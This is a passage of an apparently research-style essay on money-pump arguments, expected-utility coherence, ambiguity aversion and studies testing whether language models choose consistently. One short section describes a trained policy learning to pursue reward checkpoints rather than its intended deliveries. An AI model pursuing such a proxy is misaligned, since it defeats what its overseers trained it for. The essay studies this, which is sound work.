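Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with an academic in 1955 who is choosing among three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the extra prestige outweighs the small difference in pay, but prefers assistant to full, because that difference in pay is large. Starting with the full professorship, the academic pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to get the full professorship back. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

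An academic who foresees these offers can avoid the loss. They know they would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would mean paying to end up where they started. They therefore take the assistant post and stop swapping.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) defends a pump that works even on someone who plans ahead. The dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship, with no further offers, for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards. They would accept the last offer because they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave them with the assistant post, and they prefer the associate post to that, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing the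 first offer would then leave them with the associate post, and they prefer the full professorship minus $20. They pay the $20, although they could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

A GARP violation gives an exploiter a similar opportunity. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) describes a hypothetical "arbitrager" who buys each portfolio in the cycle when it is cheap and sells it to the agent when it is expensive. The arbitrager would make 7 tokens from the earlier agent, which spent 20 tokens on two portfolios it could have bought for 13. The agent pays no more than the market price, so its loss is a missed saving.

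The money pump index is the arbitrager's profit as a share of what the agent spends. For a cycle of purchases x₁, x₂ and so on, at prices p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

index = Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where the purchase after the last one is the first. Here the profit is 7 tokens out of 20, so the index is 35%. The same agent's CCEI is 0.8.

The two measures can disagree much more than this. The CCEI depends only on the purchase where the agent could have saved the smallest share of its spending by buying the next portfolio in the cycle, while the index adds up the savings on all the purchases. Echenique, Lee and Shum construct a cycle of three purchases. For two of them, the next portfolio would have cost exactly what the agent spent, and for the third it would have cost far less. With one choice of prices, the agent spends 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and could have saved 0.99 on the last purchase.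 Any cut in the budgets, however small, breaks the cycle where the costs are equal, so the CCEI is 1, but the index is 82.5%.

They also calculated the index for 494 American households, using two years of supermarket scanner data on food. Of these, 396 violated GARP, but the typical violation was worth only about 6% of spending, or $12.80 at the average monthly food bill of $213. Older, poorer and less educated households had more severe violations. Errors in the recorded prices, which left out coupons, could account for all of these violations, although the statistical test was biased towards that conclusion. The study measured how much a hypothetical arbitrager could have taken from these households.

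### Why a stable ranking blocks the simple pump

An agent that passes GARP but fails SEU can have a complete and transitive ranking of portfolios. It then accepts only swaps that leave it at least as high in that ranking. An exploiter therefore can't use a series of swaps to return it to its original portfolio minus a fee, as long as the agent learns nothing new along the way and judges each swap by everything it would then own.

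The arbitrager can still profit from some of these agents by accepting a loss in some rounds. The two-day agent bought (4, 1) on Monday for 9 tokens and (3, 5) on Tuesday for 8. An arbitrager who sold it those portfolios and bought each one at the other day's prices would lose 2 tokens on Monday, gain 3 on Tuesday and come out 1 ahead. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) points out that GARP excludes only the pumps in which the arbitrager doesn't lose money in any round.

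Expected-utility maximisers are open to this looser pump too. In one of Lanier and colleagues' examples, a consumer buys (1, 1) when both prices are 1 and (2, 2) when both prices are 2. The arbitrager loses 2 in the first round and gains 4 in the second. Lanier and colleagues suggest that the goods might be festive ones, which people sensibly buy more of in the festive season even at higher prices. If the goods are instead assets that pay out in two states, a risk-averse SEU agent that thinks the states equally likely would make the same purchases with budgets of 2 and 8. An agent must shift spending towards the rounds where prices are low to be safe from the looser pump, and this has nothing to do with how it treats uncertainty. So avoiding the looser pump is no particular reason for an agent to adopt SEU.

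### An agent that changes its mind

Partial news about the uncertain event can make such an agent exploitable even when simple swaps can't. Take Ellsberg's urn again, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent follows MEU and is risk-neutral, so it judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $90. If it isn't, the agent is told so and then bets on red or black for the same prize.

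In advance, the agent prefers the plan of betting on black. That plan wins on black or yellow, which together make up 60 of the 90 balls, so it is worth $60 whatever the mixture. The plan of betting on red wins on red or yellow, but there might be no yellow balls, so the agent values it at only $30.

If the agent then hears that the ball is not yellow, it updates each of its candidate probabilities by the usual rule. If there are no black balls, the ball must be red. If all 60 are black, the chance of red is 30 in 90. The chance of red is therefore at least a third, and the chance of black could be zero.

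| Final bet | Worth in advance | Worth after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $60 | $0 |

So the agent switches to red. Black was attractive only in combination with yellow, because the total number of black and yellow balls is known. Once yellow is ruled out, the agent is left with a bet on black, whose odds are unknown.

An agent that foresees this switch will expect to end up with the $30 plan. If someone offers to commit it to betting on black for a $10 fee, it will accept, since $60 minus $10 is better than $30. But it could have bet on black without paying the fee, so whatever colour the ball is, it ends up $10 worse off than if it had followed its preferred plan.

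An SEU agent never has this problem. It has one probability for red and one for black, and learning that the ball isn't yellow leaves their ratio unchanged, so it would bet on black afterwards only if it already planned to.

The exploiter has to choose news that resolves only part of the ambiguity, though. News about whether the ball has the colour with known odds never upsets the agent's plans. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), whose examples this one is based on, covers the possible partial announcements for such an urn.

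### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

How much the agent loses depends on how it deals with the prospect of changing its mind. A naive agent picks the best plan and assumes it will carry it out. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and treats that as fixed. A resolute agent picks the best plan and sticks to it, even though it would choose differently if it made the later choice afresh.

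The table shows how each responds to two offers. In the first, the agent holds a fixed bet on "red or yellow" and can pay $10 to replace it with a choice between red and black after the news. In the second, the agent has that choice for free and can pay $10 to commit to black in advance.

| Agent | Offer of a later choice for $10 | Offer of binding for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays, plans black, switches to red | Refuses, plans black, switches to red |
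| Sophisticated | Refuses | Pays and bets on black |
| Resolute | Pays and bets on black | Refuses and bets on black |

The naive agent takes a sure loss on the first offer, because it pays $10 and ends up with the bet it already had. The sophisticated agent avoids that loss but takes one on the second offer. The resolute agent takes a sure loss on neither offer. It also pays for the later choice, but this gets it the $60 plan, which it could not otherwise have had.

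The sophisticated agent would also pay up to $30 not to learn whether the ball is yellow, because without knowing this it would bet on black rather than red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at free data should be embarrassed.

### Pumps without news about the urn

Gustafsson describes a money pump that works on Ellsberg's choices by using an unrelated chance event, so the exploiter doesn't need to reveal anything about the ball. Suppose the urn and prize are the same, and a fair coin gives the agent the bet on "red or yellow" if it lands heads and the bet on black if it lands tails. Whatever colour the ball is, exactly one side of the coin wins, so the agent has an even chance of $90.

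After the toss, the exploiter offers to swap the agent's bet for another, for a fee of $10. On heads, the agent can exchange a bet on "red or yellow" for one on "black or yellow", which raises the bet's value to the agent from $30 to $60. On tails, it can exchange a bet on black for one on red, which raises the value from $0 to $30. The agent accepts either way. But before the toss, it already had an even chance of $90 whatever colour was drawn, and swapping on both heads and tails leaves that chance unchanged, so it pays $10 for nothing.

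A sophisticated agent foresees this and will pay $5 before the toss to stop the exploiter from making the offer, so it too pays for something it could have kept for free. An SEU agent would find at most one of the two swaps attractive, because one is worthwhile only if black is more likely than red, and the other only if red is more likely.

Agents with definite probabilities can also be exploited. Gustafsson considers someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This is an Allais-style violation that involves no ambiguity. Suppose this person holds the one-in-three chance in two stages. They have a two-in-three chance of reaching the second stage, where they get an even chance of $3 million. If they reach it, the exploiter will offer them $1 million for certain in place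 of the even chance. The person knows they would accept, which would leave them at the start with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, the prospect they like less. They therefore pay a small fee at the start to rule out the later offer, even though they could turn it down for free.

Some people who violate SEU can't be exploited by any of these pumps. Andrews notes that SEU doesn't allow utility to depend on the state, as it does for someone who will need money more if it rains. Someone who averages these utilities using one set of probabilities can fail the SEU test but still obeys the sure-thing principle, so they don't abandon their plans when they get partial news.

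### Is it reasonable to stick to the plan?

Resolute agents escape these pumps, so the pumps' force depends on whether an agent can be resolute and whether it would be rational to be. Economists and philosophers debated this for known odds before they turned to ambiguity. In the late 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond defended expected utility by arguing that a choice should depend only on the consequences still within reach. Mark Machina replied in 1989 that people who violate expected utility care about risks they have already borne, so we can't assess their later choices as if those risks had never existed. In his best-known example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. She prefers the toss to giving the treat to either child outright, but doesn't want to toss again once the coin has landed. The philosopher Edward McClennen named resolute choice and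 defended it as rational.

Gustafsson takes Hammond's side of the argument and rejects several ways of being resolute:

- The agent might follow the plan although it now prefers not to. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own all-things-considered preference.
- It might change its preferences to match the plan. But if it has to give up its original preferences to stay safe, that supports the view that something was wrong with them.
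- It might make itself unable to deviate. That would be an extra option, which the original problem didn't include and which might come at a price.
- It might care about keeping to its plans. Gustafsson replies that having once made a plan is no reason to follow it when the reasons for making it no longer apply.

The policy that protects agents with incomplete preferences doesn't help here. It only determines the agent's choice when the agent has no preference between the options, but the agent with the urn has to bet on black while preferring red.

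Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to resolute choice with an example about sunk costs. Suppose the agent wins nothing if the ball is yellow, unless it pays a fee in advance to add a $90 prize for yellow. If the fee is $20, the best plan is to pay it and later bet on black, which is worth $40 after the fee. If the fee is $40, the best plan is not to pay and later bet on red, which is worth $30. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. It has the same information and the same two bets in both cases, but a resolute agent bets on black if the fee was $20 and on red if it was $40, even though the cases differ only in money it has already spent and a prize it can no longer win.

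Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose a rule that reconciles the agent's beliefs with its plan by discarding the candidate probabilities that would overturn the plan. The agent that planned to bet on black would discard those that give black a probability of one in six or less. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent would then draw different conclusions from the same news, depending on what it had planned.

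They conclude that people should regard Ellsberg's choices as mistakes, perhaps a habit carried over from real life, where the person offering a bet often knows more about the odds. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009) replies that anyone who allows for ambiguity aversion must give up at least one of three things: the full range of attitudes to ambiguity, choices that ignore what is no longer possible, or a guarantee that the agent will carry out its plans. Siniscalchi gives up the guarantee and defends the sophisticated agent. On this view, the agent that pays to avoid the news still values information, but it places more value on being able to commit itself. Both sides reject naive choice because it leads to dominated outcomes, and both would test a preference by whether the person still holds it on reflection. They disagree about what a reflective person would find embarrassing,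 and no example could settle that disagreement.

This dispute matters less for predicting what a trained AI agent will do. Training by reward usually scores whole sequences of actions, so it could favour a policy that keeps to black, whether or not philosophers would call the final bet rational. Such an agent would violate SEU by making Ellsberg's choices in a one-off test, but it would not follow a dominated strategy in these sequences, so the coherence argument would fail for it.

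### Could anyone have exploited the experiment's subjects?

The market rounds in Echenique, Imai and Saito's experiment don't show whether such a person can be exploited, because no participant revised a bet after learning part of the outcome, and none could pay to commit to a choice in advance. The low SEU pass rates therefore don't measure how many participants an exploiter could have profited from.

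We can't apply the $10 loss to these people either, because the agent in that example follows MEU, which described hardly any of them. Some subjects may have had stable Allais-type preferences, which would expose them to a similar pump if they were naive or sophisticated. Others probably made mistakes. A person who errs unpredictably may also lose money, but an exploiter who relies on a particular change of mind has to predict that change.

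The separate question about two bags of chips comes closest to putting a price on ambiguity aversion. Many students turned down an extra 50 cents to avoid the unknown bag. They could have tossed a coin to pick their winning colour and then bet on the unknown bag, which would have given them an even chance of $10.50, whatever the bag contained, instead of an even chance of $10. But if the coin had landed on orange, a student would again have faced an unknown number of orange chips and might have wanted to go back to the known bag, so only a resolute student, who stuck to the plan, could have used the coin to collect the extra 50 cents.

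## Can any behaviour be described as maximising expected utility?

A coherence test is worth running only if some agent could fail it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that no agent could, unless we limit what it might care about. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. If h is the whole history of the world so far and a is an action, we can give the robot the utility function

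U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot maximises this function perfectly, and so does someone who picks portfolios at random. Grace, who disagrees with Shah about what this implies, illustrates the point with a trip to Paris. If you pay to fly there and then pay to fly back, you may have wanted to see Paris and come home, though an observer might say that you paid to end up where you started.

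If Shah is right, everything can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, including advanced agents. We then couldn't use the coherence argument's conclusion to predict anything about what those agents will do, including whether they will systematically pursue goals in the world, which is the behaviour that worries people.

### Moments or whole histories

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, developed the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He asks what the theory's "outcomes" are when an agent acts over time, and considers two answers.

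Suppose an outcome is an entire history of the universe. The agent that pays $50 for each leg of a circular trip between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley may then just prefer histories in which it makes the round trip. No sequence of choices can show that such an agent isn't maximising expected utility, because only one history ever happens.

An outcome might instead be the state of the world at a single moment. Ngo points out that even then, the traveller who pays $150 to end up back where it started has not returned to the same state, because it is older, has new memories and may be sunburned. Similarly, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later has chosen between different outcomes each time, because the second time they remember having refused. People ignore such details, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them.

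Looking only at single moments also rules out some sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no single moment with enough evidence to show whether they succeeded. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is explicitly a matter of judgement. Ngo later added a note questioning the usefulness of these two definitions, but still stands by the broad argument.

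### What the objection leaves standing

The objection works only if we know nothing about what the agent wants. If the traveller wants money and doesn't care where it has been, it has wasted $150. Money-pump arguments always rely on an assumption like this, usually that the agent prefers more of some resource. The assumption is often reasonable, because training that penalises a system for every mile will discourage it from driving in circles. But this is a claim about how people train the system, and it doesn't follow from the theorems.

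The robot's utility function is also useless for prediction. We can't write it down until we know what the robot will do, and it is as long as the list of twitches. By contrast, "it wants to win at chess" is short and helps us predict the player's moves in positions it has never seen. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly argues that every object can be modelled as an expected-utility maximiser, but that if this is a good way to model something, its behaviour will look goal-directed to the person modelling it.

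Grace replies that preferences are something inside the agent, so behaviour that looks coherent may come from incoherent preferences. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both couples behave the same way, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. Similarly, the twitching robot may have conflicting urges and an incentive to resolve them, which can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

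This reply gives coherence some content, but it requires us to know the agent's internal preferences, and Grace admits that it isn't entirely clear which internal features should count. She tentatively suggests that a preference tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in many circumstances. This makes behaviour relevant again, and it also means that a record of choices alone can't settle whether an agent is coherent.

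### How people managed to fail

Every student in the Irvine experiment maximised some utility function over slider positions. Echenique and colleagues could still find violations because their test doesn't allow such functions. It treats the outcome of a bet as the number of dollars it pays, and requires the choices to fit one set of probabilities and one concave utility function across all events and rounds.

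The two-day agent, which failed the same test, shows how much each restriction matters. When the price was 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, it bought $4 payable if it rained and $1 payable if it stayed dry. When both prices were 1, it bought $3 for rain and $5 for dry weather.

A natural change is to let the value of money depend on the weather. The agent then maximises a(r) + b(d), where r and d are its payoffs in rain and dry weather, and a and b may be different functions. These functions include the probabilities, because doubling the chance of rain has the same effect as doubling a. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) shows which part of its axiom still applies after this change if both functions are concave.

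Some records that fail SEU pass the weaker test. In an example from Echenique and Saito's supplement to the paper, an agent buys (2, 1) at prices of 3 and 2, and (3, 4) when both prices are 1. These purchases fit no risk-averse SEU model, because the agent first holds more of the more expensive asset and then more of the other when prices are equal. But both purchases are optimal if an extra dollar in the first state is worth 3 when the agent has $2 there and 1 when it has $3, while an extra dollar in the second state is worth 2 at $1 and 1 at $4. The ratios of these values are 3/2 for the first purchase and 1/1 for the second, which equal the price ratios.

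This doesn't work for the two-day agent. On Tuesday it held less money for rain and more for dry weather than it did on Monday. If a and b are concave, an extra dollar in rain would be worth at least as much on Tuesday as on Monday, and an extra dollar in dry weather would be worth no more. The value of a rain dollar relative to a dry dollar therefore can't have fallen, yet the agent's purchases imply that it fell from 2 to 1.

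If we drop concavity as well, we can explain both purchases. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely. If it rains, the agent wants a $3 bus ride, worth 4 units of utility, and a $1 hot drink, worth 1. If it stays dry, it wants a $4 swim, worth 3, and a $1 ice cream, worth 2. On Monday, paying for all four would cost 13 tokens and the agent has 9, so it does best to give up the swim. On Tuesday, all four would cost 9 tokens and it has 8, so it does best to give up the hot drink. These choices match the portfolios it bought.

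Finally, if probabilities or utilities can depend on the menu (the set of options on offer), we can explain any purchases as maximising expected utility. Echenique and Saito note this for probabilities in an earlier version of the supplement. If a risk-neutral agent's probabilities are proportional to each round's prices, every portfolio that uses up its budget has the same expected payoff, so whichever one it buys is optimal. We could also let the utility function assign 1 to whatever the agent buys from each menu and 0 to everything else, as with the twitching robot.

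| What the value of a payoff may depend on | Does it explain the two-day purchases? |
|---|---|
| Dollars, with concave utility | No |
| Dollars, with utility of any shape | No |
| Dollars and the weather, with concave utility | No |
| Dollars and the weather, with utility of any shape | Yes |
| Dollars, the weather and the menu | Yes, and any other purchases too |

If utility depends on the weather, the agent still has one fixed ranking of portfolios, so this dependence can't explain a violation of GARP. Failure becomes impossible only if utility can depend on the menu or on something else that changes between rounds.

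### When is it fair to redescribe an outcome?

We can't simply forbid dependence on the menu, because people sometimes have good reasons for it. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest who is offered a small, a medium and a large piece of cake takes the medium one. When offered only the small and medium pieces, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the pieces by size fits both choices, but the guest may be too polite to take the largest piece available.

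*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) uses a similar example from the philosopher John Broome to examine how far such explanations can go. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because choosing home over the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we treat "home" and "home, as a coward" as different outcomes.

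But we can do this with any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Broome therefore proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might qualify, but the mere fact that C was also on offer would not.

This principle gives the test some force, but someone has to judge what it is rational to care about, and they can't do that from consistency alone. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly if he had just turned down a trip to the real ones. It's hard to say whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome.

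We could let what the agent cares about determine how outcomes are described. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description that captures everything the agent cares about. Mamou's *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory presupposes such a description and does not address whether it is legitimate. But this approach allows many distinctions between outcomes. Filipović imagines an investor who cares only about returns, yet hates buying Fiat shares when Volkswagen shares are on offer and likes buying them when the alternative is Renault. If we count every such feeling as part of the outcome, the investor's circular choices become coherent.

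Baccelli and Mongin suggest developing the proposed explanation into a full theory and checking what it predicts. In Allais's case, people often say that winning nothing would hurt more if they had given up a sure prize. One way to model this is as regret, which compares what you got with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. Changing a payoff that both options share doesn't affect this comparison, so standard theories of regret predict the same preference in both of Allais's choices and can't explain most people's answers. Another way is to model it as disappointment, which compares what you got with what your own option might have paid on other tickets. The version that Baccelli and Mongin test reproduces the usual answers, but it violates the sure-thing principle, the axiom that the explanation was meant to save.

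The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the simple expected-utility rule, let utility depend on more than material goods, and put constraints on the utility function. Such a theory could still make predictions, but they would come from the constraints, whereas people usually expect them to come from the axioms.

By Broome's standard, the assumptions in the Irvine experiment look fairly safe. Money for a bus may well matter more in the rain, but a rise in a fictitious stock gives nobody a reason to value a dollar differently. Dependence on the menu is harder to rule out. A subject might hate to miss a bargain, and what counts as a bargain changes from round to round. If that feeling matters to them, they failed a test of how they value dollars, but their choices might still fit expected utility over dollars and regrets.

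### What are the outcomes for an AI system?

A researcher who gives a budget test to a language model has to decide what counts as an outcome. It could be the dollar amounts in the prompt, the effect on a user's savings, the approval of whoever reads the answer, or the answer itself. Suppose the model bets cautiously when the prompt mentions a pension and boldly when it mentions a casino. These choices may well conflict with maximising expected utility if the outcomes are dollar amounts, but they may be consistent with it if the outcome is that a saver or a gambler gets the kind of answer they want.

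With reinforcement learning, engineers know what they rewarded, but a policy can learn to pursue something else that coincided with reward during training. Suppose a delivery robot keeps driving round the block. It is wasting its battery if it pursues deliveries, but not if it learned to pursue the checkpoints that used to earn it points on the way to them. We would have to move the checkpoints or look inside the network to find out which goal it has, because watching more laps wouldn't distinguish them.

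Sometimes the user's request determines which outcomes we should use to judge an agent. If someone gives an agent a budget and asks it to make as much money as it can, we should judge how well it does that job in dollars, whatever it pursues internally. A failure would mean that the agent did the job badly, but it would tell us much less about how the agent behaves when it pursues something else, which is what the coherence argument is meant to predict.

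Nobody has settled what the outcomes are for that prediction, either for language models or for trained policies in general. A researcher can still run an informative test by naming the outcomes before seeing the choices and giving independent evidence that the system has preferences over them. Without that evidence, a failure might only mean that the researcher described the outcomes too coarsely. If the researcher may redescribe the outcomes after seeing the choices, any system can pass.

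## How have learned AI systems done on tests of consistent choice?

A language model did well on the easier of the two Irvine tests in 2023, but nobody seems to have given one the harder test. Andrews wrote in August 2026 that tests of SEU on language models' own portfolio choices "appear not to exist", and none seems to have appeared since. Researchers have instead tested parts of SEU separately. They have asked whether a model's choices form a ranking, whether it handles known odds consistently, whether its stated probabilities are consistent with each other, and whether it acts on those probabilities.

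### Dividing a budget

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran the closest counterpart to the human budget experiments. As Andrews describes it, they asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to divide budgets in four settings (risk, timing, sharing with others, and food). Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Its choices therefore came very close to fitting some utility function, which is the weakest kind of utility maximisation.

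Andrews points out that there were only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, so the model's choices had few chances to form a cycle. A high score also doesn't show that prices affected how a model divided its budget, because a model that always spent half on each good would have a CCEI of 1.

Later GARP tests gave more varied results. When Wen (2025) told models to answer as, for example, a biotechnology expert or an economist, they satisfied GARP much less often. Seror (2024) used moral choices and found differences between models. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, likewise concludes that the results depend on the prompt, the model and the subject. The 0.997 figure comes from one old model answering in one way, so we can't assume that current models would match it in every role.

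### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) also looked for cycles, without using budgets, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. There were six sets of stories, at different levels of severity. Each set covered seven principles, which makes 21 pairs, and each model saw every pair in both orders. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer.

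In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's more probable answers formed a single ranking of the seven principles. If a coin toss had decided each of the 21 pairs, the answers would have formed a ranking in only about one in 400 cases. But only eight cases showed a firm ranking, in which the model gave at least 90% probability to the implied answer for every pair.

Wasson and colleagues also checked whether the answers could come from a model that has several rankings and picks one at random each time. An agent with incomplete preferences might behave this way if it settled them afresh in each session. Only 13 of the 60 cases fitted this pattern.

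Reversing the order of the stories changed a model's ranking, or changed how its answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A betrayal doesn't become worse because it comes first on the page, so it's hard to explain these changes by saying that the models faced different outcomes. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

Averaging each model's answers over all 12 of its cases hid these inconsistencies. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. For three of those four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual cases. Pooling answers across prompts before testing for consistency could therefore make a model look more coherent than it is.

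### Ranking investments

Models do much better when the options come with numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For example, one investment might return 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably rejected investments that were clearly worse than another available one. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

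The models did worst on two other conditions. The first, reflexivity, requires a model to value an investment the same whatever its label, but moving an investment to another place on the menu could change the value a model assigned to it. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that adding a third option not change the relative chances of choosing the other two, but adding a clearly worse investment sometimes changed those chances.

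Independence of irrelevant alternatives is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is about mixing lotteries. Violations of the first affect how strongly a model prefers one option to another. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference stayed fairly stable, so these shifts in strength changed a model's choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. A model with such violations could still do well on a GARP test.

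Their completeness measure is how likely the model is to answer with one of the labels on the menu. A model with a preferential gap between two options could get a perfect score by always naming one of them, so the measure has little to do with the dispute over incomplete preferences.

### Do models have coherent values?

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 510, and fitted a utility function to the answers. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems and that larger models are more coherent. Andrews summarises the result as showing that large models behave broadly in line with expected utility, but notes that the study did not test whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function together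 explain a model's choices.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They test whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that would rather protect a forest than build a museum should also prefer protecting a larger forest to building the museum.

They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. As the versions improve, the model should choose them at least as often. A set of seven comparisons passes only if the model's rate of choosing the outcome never falls from one version to the next. The table shows the share that passed for the models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer:

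| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across all 16 configurations, the average was 59.5%. The models could identify the better version, picking it about 97% of the time when comparing two directly. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not come from scale, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse.

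This test is strict because a single dip in the choice rates fails the whole set, even if the dip comes from one or two of the 20 repetitions. On average, a curve that moves in only one direction fitted the choice rates very well (R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit), so many of the failures must have been small.

The test is lenient because a model that always chose the museum, however large the forest, would get full marks. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average choice rates barely rose from the worst version to the best. With reasoning on, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable upward trend, against 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had one of the lowest pass rates. The scores therefore partly reward models for being decisive, so I would not use them to rank models by coherence.

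Both studies could be right about the choices they collected. Most models respond to how good an outcome is, and a utility function captures much of that response, but few models choose consistently enough to pass an exact test. People's budget choices also fit a utility function well but not exactly.

Failure rates also varied by subject. When the models answered without reasoning, their average pass rate was 68% on questions about life and species, but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from.

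### Gambles with known odds

The newest models come close to maximising expected value when the odds are known and little is at stake. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each offer 50 times to find the payment at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. A model that maximises expected value chooses the gamble over 9 tokens but takes a sure 11, which their method scores as a switch at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

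Newer models also gave steadier answers. Rewording the question or reversing the options barely changed the answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 was less steady, and its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure payments together or one at a time.

Mikaelson and colleagues think these two trends have the same cause. A model that calculates the expected value will get the same answer whatever the question's wording. Older models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the options together or could write out their reasoning, which supports this explanation because both make the calculation easier.

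Models can also choose consistently without maximising the average. In some of the researchers' more realistic scenarios, a bad result triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models chose cautiously in these scenarios, and rewording barely changed their choices. Rewording changed their choices much more when a bad result just meant less revenue or fewer trips. The researchers tentatively suggest that models are consistent when one rule clearly fits the situation, whether that is to maximise the average or to avoid the disaster above all else.

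Their caution also grew with the stakes. In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times a given average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows roughly how much of the average payoff each model would give up to avoid the risk:

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
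| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

Mikaelson and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models don't maximise expected value as a general policy, but it is not evidence against expected utility. An agent whose utility is the square root of its payoff would give up 6.7% whatever the stakes, and one with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4%. A utility function that is almost straight for small sums and bends more for large ones would produce the rising pattern. A single gamble with known odds cannot refute expected utility, because every switching point is consistent with some utility function.

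We also shouldn't count it as a violation when a model chooses differently for different people, because a payoff to someone else is a different outcome from a payoff to oneself. A careful adviser might well treat the two differently. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of the average payoff when choosing for a human and much less when choosing for themselves, while GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices for everyone.

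### The axioms, and a dislike of unknown odds

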